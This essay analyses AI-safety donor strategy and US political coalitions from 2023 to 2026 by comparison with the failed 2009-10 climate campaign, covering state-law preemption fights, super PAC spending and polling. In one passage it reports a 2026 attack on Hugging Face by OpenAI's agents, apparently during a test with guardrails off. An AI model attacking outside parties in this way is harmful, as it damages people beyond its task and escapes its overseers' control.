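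Health reform also had more time. Republicans first made a serious attempt to repeal it in 2017, seven years after it passed and more than three years after people began to use its main benefits. Patients and activists filled town-hall meetings, as the Tea Party had in 2009, and the repeal failed in the Senate by one vote, John McCain's. This supports Skocpol's choice of example. But the law of July 2025 also cut Medicaid, which health reform had expanded, so deeply that the Congressional Budget Office expected about ten million more people to be uninsured by 2034. Medicaid's more than 70 million beneficiaries and the hospitals that lobbied for it in every state could not stop the cuts, so the owners of electric cars had little chance of saving their own benefits.

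Foundations had some influence on which technologies had political support. None of the 2,502 grants in Nisbet's sample supported nuclear power, and $1.3 million went to carbon capture, compared with more than $140 million for renewable energy and efficiency. Donors had been told that Republicans preferred nuclear power and carbon capture. Although they could not have known in 2015 what Congress would protect in 2025, funding these technologies alongside renewables and efficiency would have been a cheap way to insure against a change of government. Nisbet recommended something like this in 2018, and noted that Hewlett had already begun to fund a group that promoted energy policies to the centre-right.

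In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters elected several politicians who had campaigned for climate measures. *What the midterm results mean for our climate* (2026), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, still calls another federal investment on the scale of the 2022 law unlikely before 2029, because Trump can veto one until then. The deadline for starting construction on wind and solar farms to qualify for federal credits has passed, and developers who missed it must finish by the end of 2027 to qualify. After that, most of the remaining federal money for cutting emissions will go to the industries whose credits Republicans kept.

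## The AI coalitions that donors have financed, 2023 to 2026

Like the climate foundations, donors who worry about catastrophic risks from AI first paid for expertise. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and allied donors funded policy fellowships, think tanks and work on technical standards. The large election spending came later, after an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Much of that money came from AI companies and people who had grown rich from them.

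### Experts in government and in the companies

According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, people worried about AI have mostly worked behind the scenes. They took research jobs at the leading AI companies, joined governments, or went to think tanks where they could lobby for caution.

Transformer credits this approach with several results. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included transparency rules. Britain's AI Security Institute hired technical staff from the leading companies to test new models, and other countries set up similar bodies. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contained transparency requirements and provisions on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Safety advocates working inside regulatory bodies had pressed for both. Safety researchers at the companies secured significant computing power for their work.

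None of this needed a vote in the US Congress. An expert can achieve a lot by advising an official who has the power to act, but the next official can undo it just as easily. President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the EU has since postponed parts of its law. The advocates' effect is also hard to isolate, because many others wanted governments to test AI models and make companies disclose more about them.

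In 2025 the research group Social Change Lab concluded that most AI advocacy had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". The group studies social movements and thought one would suit this cause, so it may have been inclined to criticize the insiders. But Transformer describes the field in much the same way.

### Protesters and possible allies

PauseAI, the best-known protest group, wants governments to halt development of the most advanced AI. Felix de Simone, an organising director at its American branch, used to work in environmental policy. He told Transformer that climate campaigners had learned not to trust industry, and he criticised AI-safety people who still regard some AI companies as the "good guys".

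The protests have been small. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". In 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike, including Michael Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London after a brief PauseAI protest left him frustrated. Later that year OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from a member of another group, Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

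Other donors and campaigners have looked for allied groups that already have members. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic AI risk, has appealed to churches, unions and conservatives. Other foundations have become involved through an initiative called Humanity AI.

Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Social Change Lab report, thought a broad movement could work if its members shared one overall goal, as climate groups do, but she was unsure whether people worried about AI could agree on one. Screenwriters who strike over AI clauses in their contracts have little to do with residents who oppose a data centre, and neither group has much contact with researchers who write about superintelligence.

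Sceptics worry more about a popular movement spreading bad ideas than about disunity. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expects passionate newcomers with a poor grasp of the subject to overwhelm the safety groups, and cites arguments about data centres' water use as an example. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in September 2025 that a popular movement would promote misguided proposals. By then, however, a broad alliance had won its first big vote in Congress.

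### The Senate vote of 1 July 2025

The Republican budget bill that cut the clean-energy credits in 2025 also contained, for a few weeks, a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Barring states from making their own laws on a subject through a federal rule is called preemption. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, so the states would have lost their rules without getting federal ones. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

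The margin is a poor guide to how many senators wanted states to regulate AI, because supporters of a clause that is sure to lose have little reason to vote for it. Republicans soon tried again to pass it.

In *The Flood*, Leicht calls the alliance against the moratorium "almost impossibly broad", stretching from Democratic Party insiders to the kind of people who ran the right-wing site Breitbart News in 2016. It included child-safety groups, labour unions, populists and AI-safety organisations. Child-safety groups had an interest in state laws that protect minors, and unions in laws that protect workers. AI-safety groups wanted to keep state rules for the most powerful models. They could work together without agreeing on what the states should do, because they only had to agree that Congress should not stop the states from acting.

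The big political money came after the vote. In August 2025 the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the president of OpenAI, Greg Brockman, backed a new network called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet that draws on a Politico investigation, describes the opposing coalition as technology-policy veterans, consumer advocates, antitrust groups and AI engineers who had made fortunes from a technology they feared. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up the coalition's main political network, Public First.

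### Later attempts to override the states

By November 2025, Republicans in Congress were circulating new language to block state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 11 December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. His executive order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The White House proposed a national framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that some state laws were already invalid. None of these was an act of Congress (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*).

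On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. This was a harder test for the alliance because this time Congress was offering something in return. According to Leicht, the draft would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and strengthened the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year.

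House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze on state laws.

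Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First, went further and ran ads against Trahan. By Leicht's account, the ads left out the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Leicht, who liked the draft and admits that this biases him, criticizes the safety groups for two bets. They expected better offers later, as public concern grew and more states passed laws. They also committed themselves to the allies who had beaten the moratorium, most of whom would never trade state laws for narrow rules on catastrophic risk. So the alliance is good at blocking bills, but its safety members cannot easily accept a compromise that mainly benefits them. A politician who cares about AI safety but disagrees with unions or child-safety groups on other matters may avoid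 the subject. Leicht accepts that the draft would probably have failed anyway and that the groups' choices were reasonable.

The first bet has worked so far. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would stop states from imposing new requirements on them for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their protections for minors and their rules for businesses that use AI. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a further revision that would preserve any state law stricter than the federal one. This is a much better offer than the one the safety groups refused five months earlier.

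They were lucky as well as patient, because Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress and Trahan no longer needed to please a Republican majority. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her party will have 56 senators, so she would need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could still veto the bill.

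So far the alliance has held. On 22 November the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress to preserve states' authority to protect consumers, workers and children, but the governors also thought Washington should oversee risks of national and international scope (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, similarly wanted states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks, though he opposed a three-year freeze (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

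AI-risk donors care most about the risks that the governors would leave to Washington. If Congress offered to override only the state rules on catastrophic risk and replace them with weak federal ones, child-safety groups and unions would lose little. They would then have less reason to fight the bill, though they might still do so.

### State laws with and without the companies

State legislators have kept passing AI laws. In September 2026 two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, became law with the backing of OpenAI and Anthropic. On 29 September the White House announced an accord with AI companies, but it is voluntary.

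Company support makes a bill easier to pass, though Connecticut passed a broad AI bill without it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, opposed the bill and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it. Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one based on notifying people. It did so after xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law, but before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

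The White House was the decisive opponent in Utah. Fiefia's bill would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and allowed whistleblowers to sue. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the administration told the leader of the state Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in the primary for the seat, 69.5% to 30.5%. Opposing the White House on AI evidently did not ruin him with Utah's Republicans, though nobody has shown that the AI bill won him the primary. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

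### The rival political committees

Leading the Future and Public First are networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation of AI in place of state laws, while Public First supports candidates who favour stricter rules. Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to support friendly candidates and oppose hostile ones.

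Safety money and industry money are hard to separate. Public First Action, a non-profit in the Public First network, has raised $80 million, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* attributes half of it to the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) therefore counts Anthropic's gifts together with those of OpenAI's leaders and investors, as part of more than $180 million from one industry. This grouping is a little unfair to Public First's other donors, some of whom want rules that the companies would dislike, but Anthropic, its largest known donor, has a direct interest in what the rules require.

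Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the gift on elections. This condition matters less than it seems, because a gift that pays for lobbying can free other donors' money for campaigns.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman |
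| Money raised | $80 million (Public First Action) | $125 million |
| Spending on the midterms | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Of those, elected | 10 | 41 |

The spending and results come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit. Its figure for Public First's spending came from Public First itself. The results were not final because two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

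Federal records give much lower totals. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, puts spending by AI-safety and populist committees at $44.4 million and spending by industry committees at $27.9 million. Her figures cover only what committees reported spending directly for or against federal candidates. The networks' own totals probably also include state races and other expenses. Leading the Future, for example, spent more than $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. By either count, the side that wanted more regulation spent more.

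### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks spent more on Alex Bores's Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat than on any other contest. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had written the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future made him its first major target. It spent $8 million to defeat him, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. ynet reports that everyone who supported him because of regulation spent a total of $19 million.

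Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten a prominent advocate of regulation while spending about half as much as the other side, but Lasher might well have won anyway.

The victory also damaged Leading the Future's fundraising. OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the network's named donors, said in October that he would give no more. Leading the Future had announced commitments of $140 million but appears to have spent less than half of that.

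Many early donors on the safety side were also unhappy, according to Leicht, because they felt their money had been drawn into an escalating contest that enriched campaign consultants. He thinks politicians learned from the fight to avoid AI, since either position might attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. He blames the small number of safety organisations, because two big networks that each want to look powerful will tend to spend against each other in the same districts. He wants donors to finance many separate groups with different politics, and to start before AI company employees become rich from their companies' expected stock-market listings.

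Leicht reports a reasonable answer from Public First's supporters, who say that if nobody had defended Bores, other legislators might have concluded that Leading the Future could end the career of anyone who regulated AI.

### The November 2026 results

Both networks became cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that AI committees had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections.

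Because these committees often back likely winners, their success rates are almost meaningless. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, but many ran in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found the same pattern at Fairshake, whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Supporting sure winners may still give a committee access to grateful legislators.

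Leading the Future's one large bet in a general election failed. In the last weeks of the race, a committee linked to it spent between $4 million and $5 million trying to save Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had campaigned on protecting children online. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, presumably counting only those they supported in the general election.

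Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote important state AI laws. In North Carolina it had spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, win a close primary. It also supported a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has proposed a law on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

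Two smaller groups that want regulation, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed 11 candidates between them, and all 11 lost. Democrats won at least 259 House seats that year and took states that Republicans had thought safe, so a group that opposed vulnerable Republicans could have had a perfect record without changing any votes.

Winning candidates may also disappoint the groups that paid for their advertisements. Leading the Future supported Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who now calls for "federal guardrails", and Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who came out in favour of state AI rules. The network may not need the candidates it supports to share all its views, because blocking a bill takes fewer allies than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

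### What voters think about AI

Americans favoured regulating AI before any of this money reached them. In September 2025 Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In a Pew poll published two months later, nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites both polls.

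The Gallup question combines AI safety with data security, which almost everyone favours, so it probably overstates support for any particular AI law. It also doesn't measure how much people care. The NBC exit poll of November 2026 is better evidence of that. In it, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good.

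But that question also covered two subjects at once, and data centres may account for much of the answer. People who live near data centres complain about their noise and electricity use. According to Gage, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them. ynet reports that 659 Democratic election advertisements mentioned data centres in the 2026 campaign, up from none between 2020 and 2024. The article attributes the regulators' success largely to their decision to talk about jobs, children and data centres instead of human extinction.

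Some politicians did mention extinction. In his victory speech, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, accused technology billionaires of building bunkers while warning that their own products might wipe out humanity. But the exit poll does not show how many voters had that danger in mind, so an AI-risk donor should not read the 56% as support for rules on advanced models.

Voters in both parties may worry about AI to a similar degree, but their politicians have begun to divide over it. Democrats ran against the technology companies, while Trump argued that the country had to beat China. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quoted Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, who said after the election that the China argument "did not resonate at all" where her party most needed it. De Simone of PauseAI had warned a year earlier that AI could become as partisan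 an issue as climate change.

Some House members are trying to prevent that. In November they launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran. Its more than two dozen members plan to write AI bills together and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions or is hacked.

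## What the climate case implies for AI-risk donors

Writers on AI strategy often draw lessons from climate change, but usually from the climate movement's whole history and seldom from the defeat of 2010. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, offers AI-safety advocates five lessons. Resources, a magazine from the research institute Resources for the Future, draws lessons from two decades of energy policy. Transformer quotes Erik Hoel, who in 2023 recommended that AI-safety advocates copy climate activists' "panic, lobbying, and outrage". None of these articles mentions Skocpol. Leicht doesn't cite her either, though he has reached some of her conclusions in a different way.

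Her explanation of the defeat depended on conditions such as corporate partners who could accept the talks failing. Only some of those conditions hold for AI.

### Companies on both sides

USCAP's companies could sign its blueprint while their trade associations fought the cap-and-trade bill. AI companies can likewise support regulation while people or groups tied to them oppose it. OpenAI backed two California AI laws in 2026, while its president, Greg Brockman, was a leading donor to the network that opposes state regulation. Brockman gave his own money, but a safety group negotiating with OpenAI would be unwise to ignore his donations.

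AI safety groups look to be in a better bargaining position than environmental groups were in 2009. Skocpol thought environmental groups conceded too much because they needed a law and the companies did not. AI companies, however, want Congress to give them relief from state laws. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief economist claims that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, but the claim still shows how much the industry wants a deal. Safety groups can therefore turn down a weak offer, as they did in June 2026, with some hope of a better one.

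Environmental groups had a similar bargaining chip in 2010 in the Environmental Protection Agency's power to regulate greenhouse gases. Senate negotiators were willing to give it up, which angered the Sierra Club and Greenpeace. If AI-safety groups traded state AI laws for federal rules on catastrophic risk, they could cause the same kind of split, because unions and child-safety groups would lose laws they cared about and get little in return.

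### Approval without organisation

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht observed in February 2025 that most people support safety regulation when pollsters ask about it but don't mention it when asked to name their priorities. Skocpol had said much the same about polls on carbon. Exit polls from November 2026 suggest that voters now care much more about AI, but they probably still don't give catastrophic risk the same priority. In an Anthropic survey cited in *Notes from the other existential risk*, job loss was the most common concern, at 64%, and rogue AI was the least common, at 27%.

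People who live near proposed data centres have organised most effectively. According to Resources, local opposition has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of potential data-centre investment, and more than a dozen states have considered moratoria on construction. These are the kind of supporters Skocpol wanted, because they turn up at meetings and can frighten legislators. But developers can give many of them what they want. Resources advises companies to hire locally, avoid large tax breaks and support local institutions. Residents who accept such an offer have no further reason to call their senators about audits of AI models.

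In Waging Nonviolence (2025), a writer from Social Change Lab notes that campaigns against particular AI harms have stayed local and separate, whereas the climate movement brought its different concerns together. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommends a similar "big tent" for AI. It argues that growing AI capabilities drive risks ranging from misinformation to human extinction, just as greenhouse gases cause droughts, heat waves and rising seas.

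The comparison between climate and AI is weaker than it looks. Cutting a ton of carbon slightly reduces all the harms of climate change, so climate groups with different worries could support the same bill. AI groups may need separate clauses for their different worries, because a law on chatbots for children may do nothing to stop an advanced model from helping someone make a weapon.

### Republican votes

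USCAP relied on companies to win over Republicans, while the campaign against the 2025 moratorium had better messengers. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht credits Steve Bannon, a populist broadcaster and former Trump adviser, and Senator Marsha Blackburn with bringing popular opposition to the moratorium into the Senate. Both have a following among the conservative activists whom USCAP could not reach. But they were helping to block a federal law, and may not support passing one.

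A federal AI-safety law will still be hard to pass. Even with their new majority, Senate Democrats will be four votes short of overcoming a filibuster, or nine short if five of them defect. Budget reconciliation, which Democrats used for health reform and later the 2022 climate law, offers little help because most AI-safety rules involve neither taxes nor spending. Unless Trump signs the bill, enacting it before 2029 would also take two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. If everyone votes and every Democrat supports the override, that means winning over 11 of the 44 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

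Republican and Democratic voters worry about AI to a similar degree, which is some comfort to donors. But Republican concern about the climate was also growing until 2007, and doubts about global warming then spread quickly. Voters' agreement on AI could disappear just as fast if party leaders and broadcasters decide to attack regulation.

### Opponents

After Al Gore announced his advertising plans, the coal industry used them to raise money for its own ads. Leicht thinks AI-safety money also helps its opponents raise funds, and that they can derail a conspicuous campaign for a fraction of its cost. The defeat of Alex Bores fits this view, though he was never the favourite. Attacks by opponents can also provoke a reaction, and NDTV Profit reports that the one on Bores mobilised AI-safety advocates.

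The AI industry has money and a friendly White House, but no popular movement like the Tea Party has formed to oppose rules such as audits. This may be the most important difference from 2009. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that climate change has billions of emitters, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. Rules for those companies would not visibly raise a family's electricity bill, so opponents would struggle to find a number as frightening as the $3,100 a year that opponents of the carbon cap said it would cost a family.

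A concentrated industry can also organise more easily, and those likely to lose from Waxman-Markey lobbied more effectively than those likely to gain. AI companies also have an attractive argument that fossil fuel companies lacked, which is that their technology could help cure diseases such as cancer.

AI-risk donors face an additional problem because some have ties to AI companies. According to Leicht, senior Trump administration officials already monitor AI-safety funding and dismiss advice they can trace to the major donors. He fears that if donors fund a popular movement, politicians will treat even spontaneous public anger as bought by the rich. Anthropic's own stake in AI rules makes this problem worse.

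### Is there time?

The law that Health Care for America Now (HCAN) campaigned for passed nearly three years after Atlantic Philanthropies made the first planning grants. Many AI-risk donors fear that dangerous systems could arrive in less time. Joseph Miller of PauseAI's British branch finds encouragement in the campaign against slavery, but Transformer notes that the campaign took two decades to outlaw the slave trade and three more to abolish slavery completely.

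Around 2023, Second Thoughts urged AI-safety advocates to start building policy organisations before they had settled on an agenda. Many of the better-drafted parts of the 2022 climate law came from organisations of this kind, which had spent years studying policy and getting to know politicians.

A lack of time is a reason to look for allies as well as to work through insiders. HCAN saved time by drawing on the members of existing unions and community groups. A donor with no time to build local organisations could do the same, but the existing groups would want something in return.

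### The case for a narrow coalition

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht proposed that safety groups accept limits on state AI laws in exchange for federal rules on the most advanced models. He thought safety groups would do badly as junior partners in a larger alliance. A union that can get a bill about jobs has little reason to insist on rules about catastrophic risk. When a bill is close to passing and dropping one clause would satisfy the industry, legislators are likely to drop the clause with the fewest supporters. Leading the Future might fail to defeat a popular bill on child safety, for example, but could still get the section on advanced models removed.

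A small group of experts can also change its demands quickly, whereas supporters who have campaigned for a demand may see a change to it as a betrayal. Leicht points out that a movement built around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, or around a training threshold of 10^25 operations, would already be out of date. The FRONTIER Act uses a threshold ten times higher.

Alliances could also damage safety groups' reputations. In early 2025 Leicht advised these groups against opportunistic alliances with environmentalists opposed to data centres or with businesses worried about the labour market. If a broad bill contained one foolish provision, opponents would blame the safety groups for it in every later fight. A forum comment, *In my experience, the vast majority of people in AI safety*, raises a similar worry about "conflationary alliances", in which people agree on a slogan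 but mean different things by it.

Leicht's timing looks wrong so far. He wanted a deal before the 2026 midterms because he expected safety groups to lose influence afterwards. Instead, Lori Trahan offered them better terms. According to Lau and colleagues, her revised bill would add audits and disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors largely without people. That is the kind of specialised provision he expected to be dropped. But he was mostly worried about the last stage of bargaining, which the bill has not reached.

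### The case for a broad coalition

A narrow coalition has few votes to offer. Leicht fairly summarizes the argument against his own position, which is that Democrats will drive technology regulation and no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion. Even Leading the Future's spokesman tells people who want regulation to seek "a broad coalition for action", though he presumably means one that includes the industry.

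In *Notes from the other existential risk*, the campaigner uses a theory from the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change requires a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to put into practice. For a long time, climate advocates had a crisis and ideas but no disruptive movement. The campaigner sees the same lack of a movement in the response to the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. People were shocked, others replied that it was only a test with the guardrails off, and news coverage faded. The November elections suggest that voters were still concerned after that, but Skocpol's complaint about the carbon cap campaign was that public concern was not organised.

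Others who want a broader campaign blame the safety groups. *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* criticizes the field for producing many papers but doing almost no coalition-building. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published after a violent attack, suggests that such violence was foreseeable once experts had raised the alarm without giving frightened people a political outlet. That is plausible, though broad movements have violent members too.

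Allies could also help defend a law after it passes. AI-safety rules will be unusually hard to defend because their success is the absence of a catastrophe, which is harder to show people than the wind farms climate campaigners can point to. If a law protected a union's members from automation and also required audits of advanced models, the union would have a concrete reason to defend the law and might end up protecting the audits as well.

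Putting audits in a broader law might not protect them, because Congress can repeal one part of a law and keep another. In 2025 it cut the credits for electric cars while keeping those for nuclear plants. Donors who want allies to defend the audits should make sure those allies have a reason to care about the audits themselves.

Leicht doubts that the alliance that defeated the moratorium could pass a law, even though it looks like a ready-made broad coalition. To pass one, its members would have to choose among the state laws they had united to protect, and they would disagree more as the bill became more specific. In *The Flood*, Leicht says the alliance "can't be reoriented easily".

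One example of such a change comes from Washington State, where groups that refused to support the 2016 carbon tax later wrote their own measure together, though voters rejected that too. Trahan's revised bill makes the problem a little easier because it would preserve stricter state laws. Unions and child-safety groups could accept it without losing anything, but they would still need a reason to work for it.

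### A donor's calculation

The choice depends on how likely each bill is to pass, how long the law would last, and how much the broad bill would reduce catastrophic risk. The numbers below are invented to show how these judgements interact.

Suppose a narrow bill has a 10% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 50% chance of surviving, while a broad bill has a 20% chance of passing and then an 80% chance of surviving. The narrow bill's chance of doing both is 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.05, and the broad bill's is 0.20 × 0.80, or 0.16. The broad bill therefore has the higher expected value if it keeps more than 0.05 ÷ 0.16, or about 31%, of the narrow bill's safety value.

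| Assumption (all figures invented) | Narrow bill passes / survives | Broad bill passes / survives | Share of value the broad bill must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% / 50% | 20% / 80% | 31% |
| Allies add no votes | 10% / 50% | 10% / 80% | 63% |
| Allies don't help the law survive | 10% / 50% | 20% / 50% | 50% |
| Industry accepts the narrow bill | 30% / 50% | 20% / 80% | 94% |
| Allies' demands make the bill harder to pass | 10% / 50% | 5% / 80% | 125% |
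| The narrow law has almost no defenders | 10% / 20% | 20% / 80% | 13% |

Where the share is above 100%, the broad bill would have to do more about catastrophic risk than the narrow one, which is unlikely.

These figures treat a repealed law as worthless. A donor who expects the greatest danger within three years may disagree, because a law could do most of its good before anyone repealed it. If survival didn't matter, the broad bill would have to keep 50% of the value. Separately, if the broad campaign cost twice as much and the donor could use the difference equally well elsewhere, the 31% would double to about 63%.

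The share is the hardest part to estimate, and Leicht's warning about junior partners applies to it. Suppose the safety clauses have a 40% chance of remaining in a broad bill that passes, and would then be three-quarters as strong as in the narrow bill. The share is 0.40 × 0.75, or 30%, which is just too low for the broad bill to be better. But the terms of a coalition can matter as much as its size. If the allies agreed in advance to defend the clauses and this raised the chance to 60%, the share would be 45% and the broad bill would be clearly better.

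The climate evidence does little to help donors estimate the other figures. Washington State's broad coalition did only slightly better than the narrow campaign before it. That hardly justifies assuming that a broad coalition doubles the chance of passage, though a referendum is a poor guide to the Senate. The 80% chance that a law survives may also be too high, given how quickly Congress cut back the 2022 climate law.

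### What donors could copy from HCAN

HCAN made its members agree on a detailed programme before the campaign began. An AI coalition could do the same. Unions and child-safety groups would endorse audits and incident reporting, and AI-safety groups would endorse protections for workers and children. Each member would promise not to accept a deal that dropped another's main demand. Nobody could enforce this promise, but if a group refused to make it, donors would learn before the campaign began that the group might accept such a deal. Because technical standards change, the programme could also call for an agency to set training thresholds rather than specify them in advance.

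HCAN also required the organisations on its steering committee to contribute staff and money. A similar rule would help AI donors distinguish real allies from groups that join to get a grant. It might also weaken the accusation that a few rich people invented the campaign. Like HCAN, an AI coalition would probably need to charge less to groups with many members but little money.

Early money allowed HCAN's partners to plan for a long fight. Leicht argues that early money matters for AI too, because new political groups need time to hire experienced staff, test their messages and earn a reputation in Washington. He warns that employees of AI companies who wait to donate until their shares make them rich may find few organisations able to use their money well. He suggests that these employees announce now what kinds of work they would fund, and that established funders start the organisations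 in the meantime.

Skocpol and Leicht both want donors to back several coalitions at once. Leicht wants separate groups that can talk to national-security conservatives, pro-technology moderates and left-wing populists in their own terms. He would even welcome some fighting between those groups, since nobody yet knows which safety policy is best. Taking that too far is risky, because the rival cap-and-dividend bill complicated the Senate talks in 2010 and did not pass either.

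Separate coalitions also need to look separate. Leicht accepts that radical protesters can help moderates, but only if the public can tell them apart. That becomes difficult when the same donors pay for both.

US tax law limits how foundations can fund any of this. A private foundation that lobbies, or earmarks a grant for lobbying, generally must pay a penalty tax. Foundations may pay for non-partisan research and give general support to public charities, which can do a limited amount of lobbying. Neither foundations nor charities may support candidates. Other kinds of non-profit can lobby without a spending limit, but their donors get no tax deduction. Atlantic had more freedom than most foundations because it was based in Bermuda. An American foundation that wanted to support a campaign like HCAN could pay for research and public education, but would need individual donors or unions to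 cover most of the lobbying.
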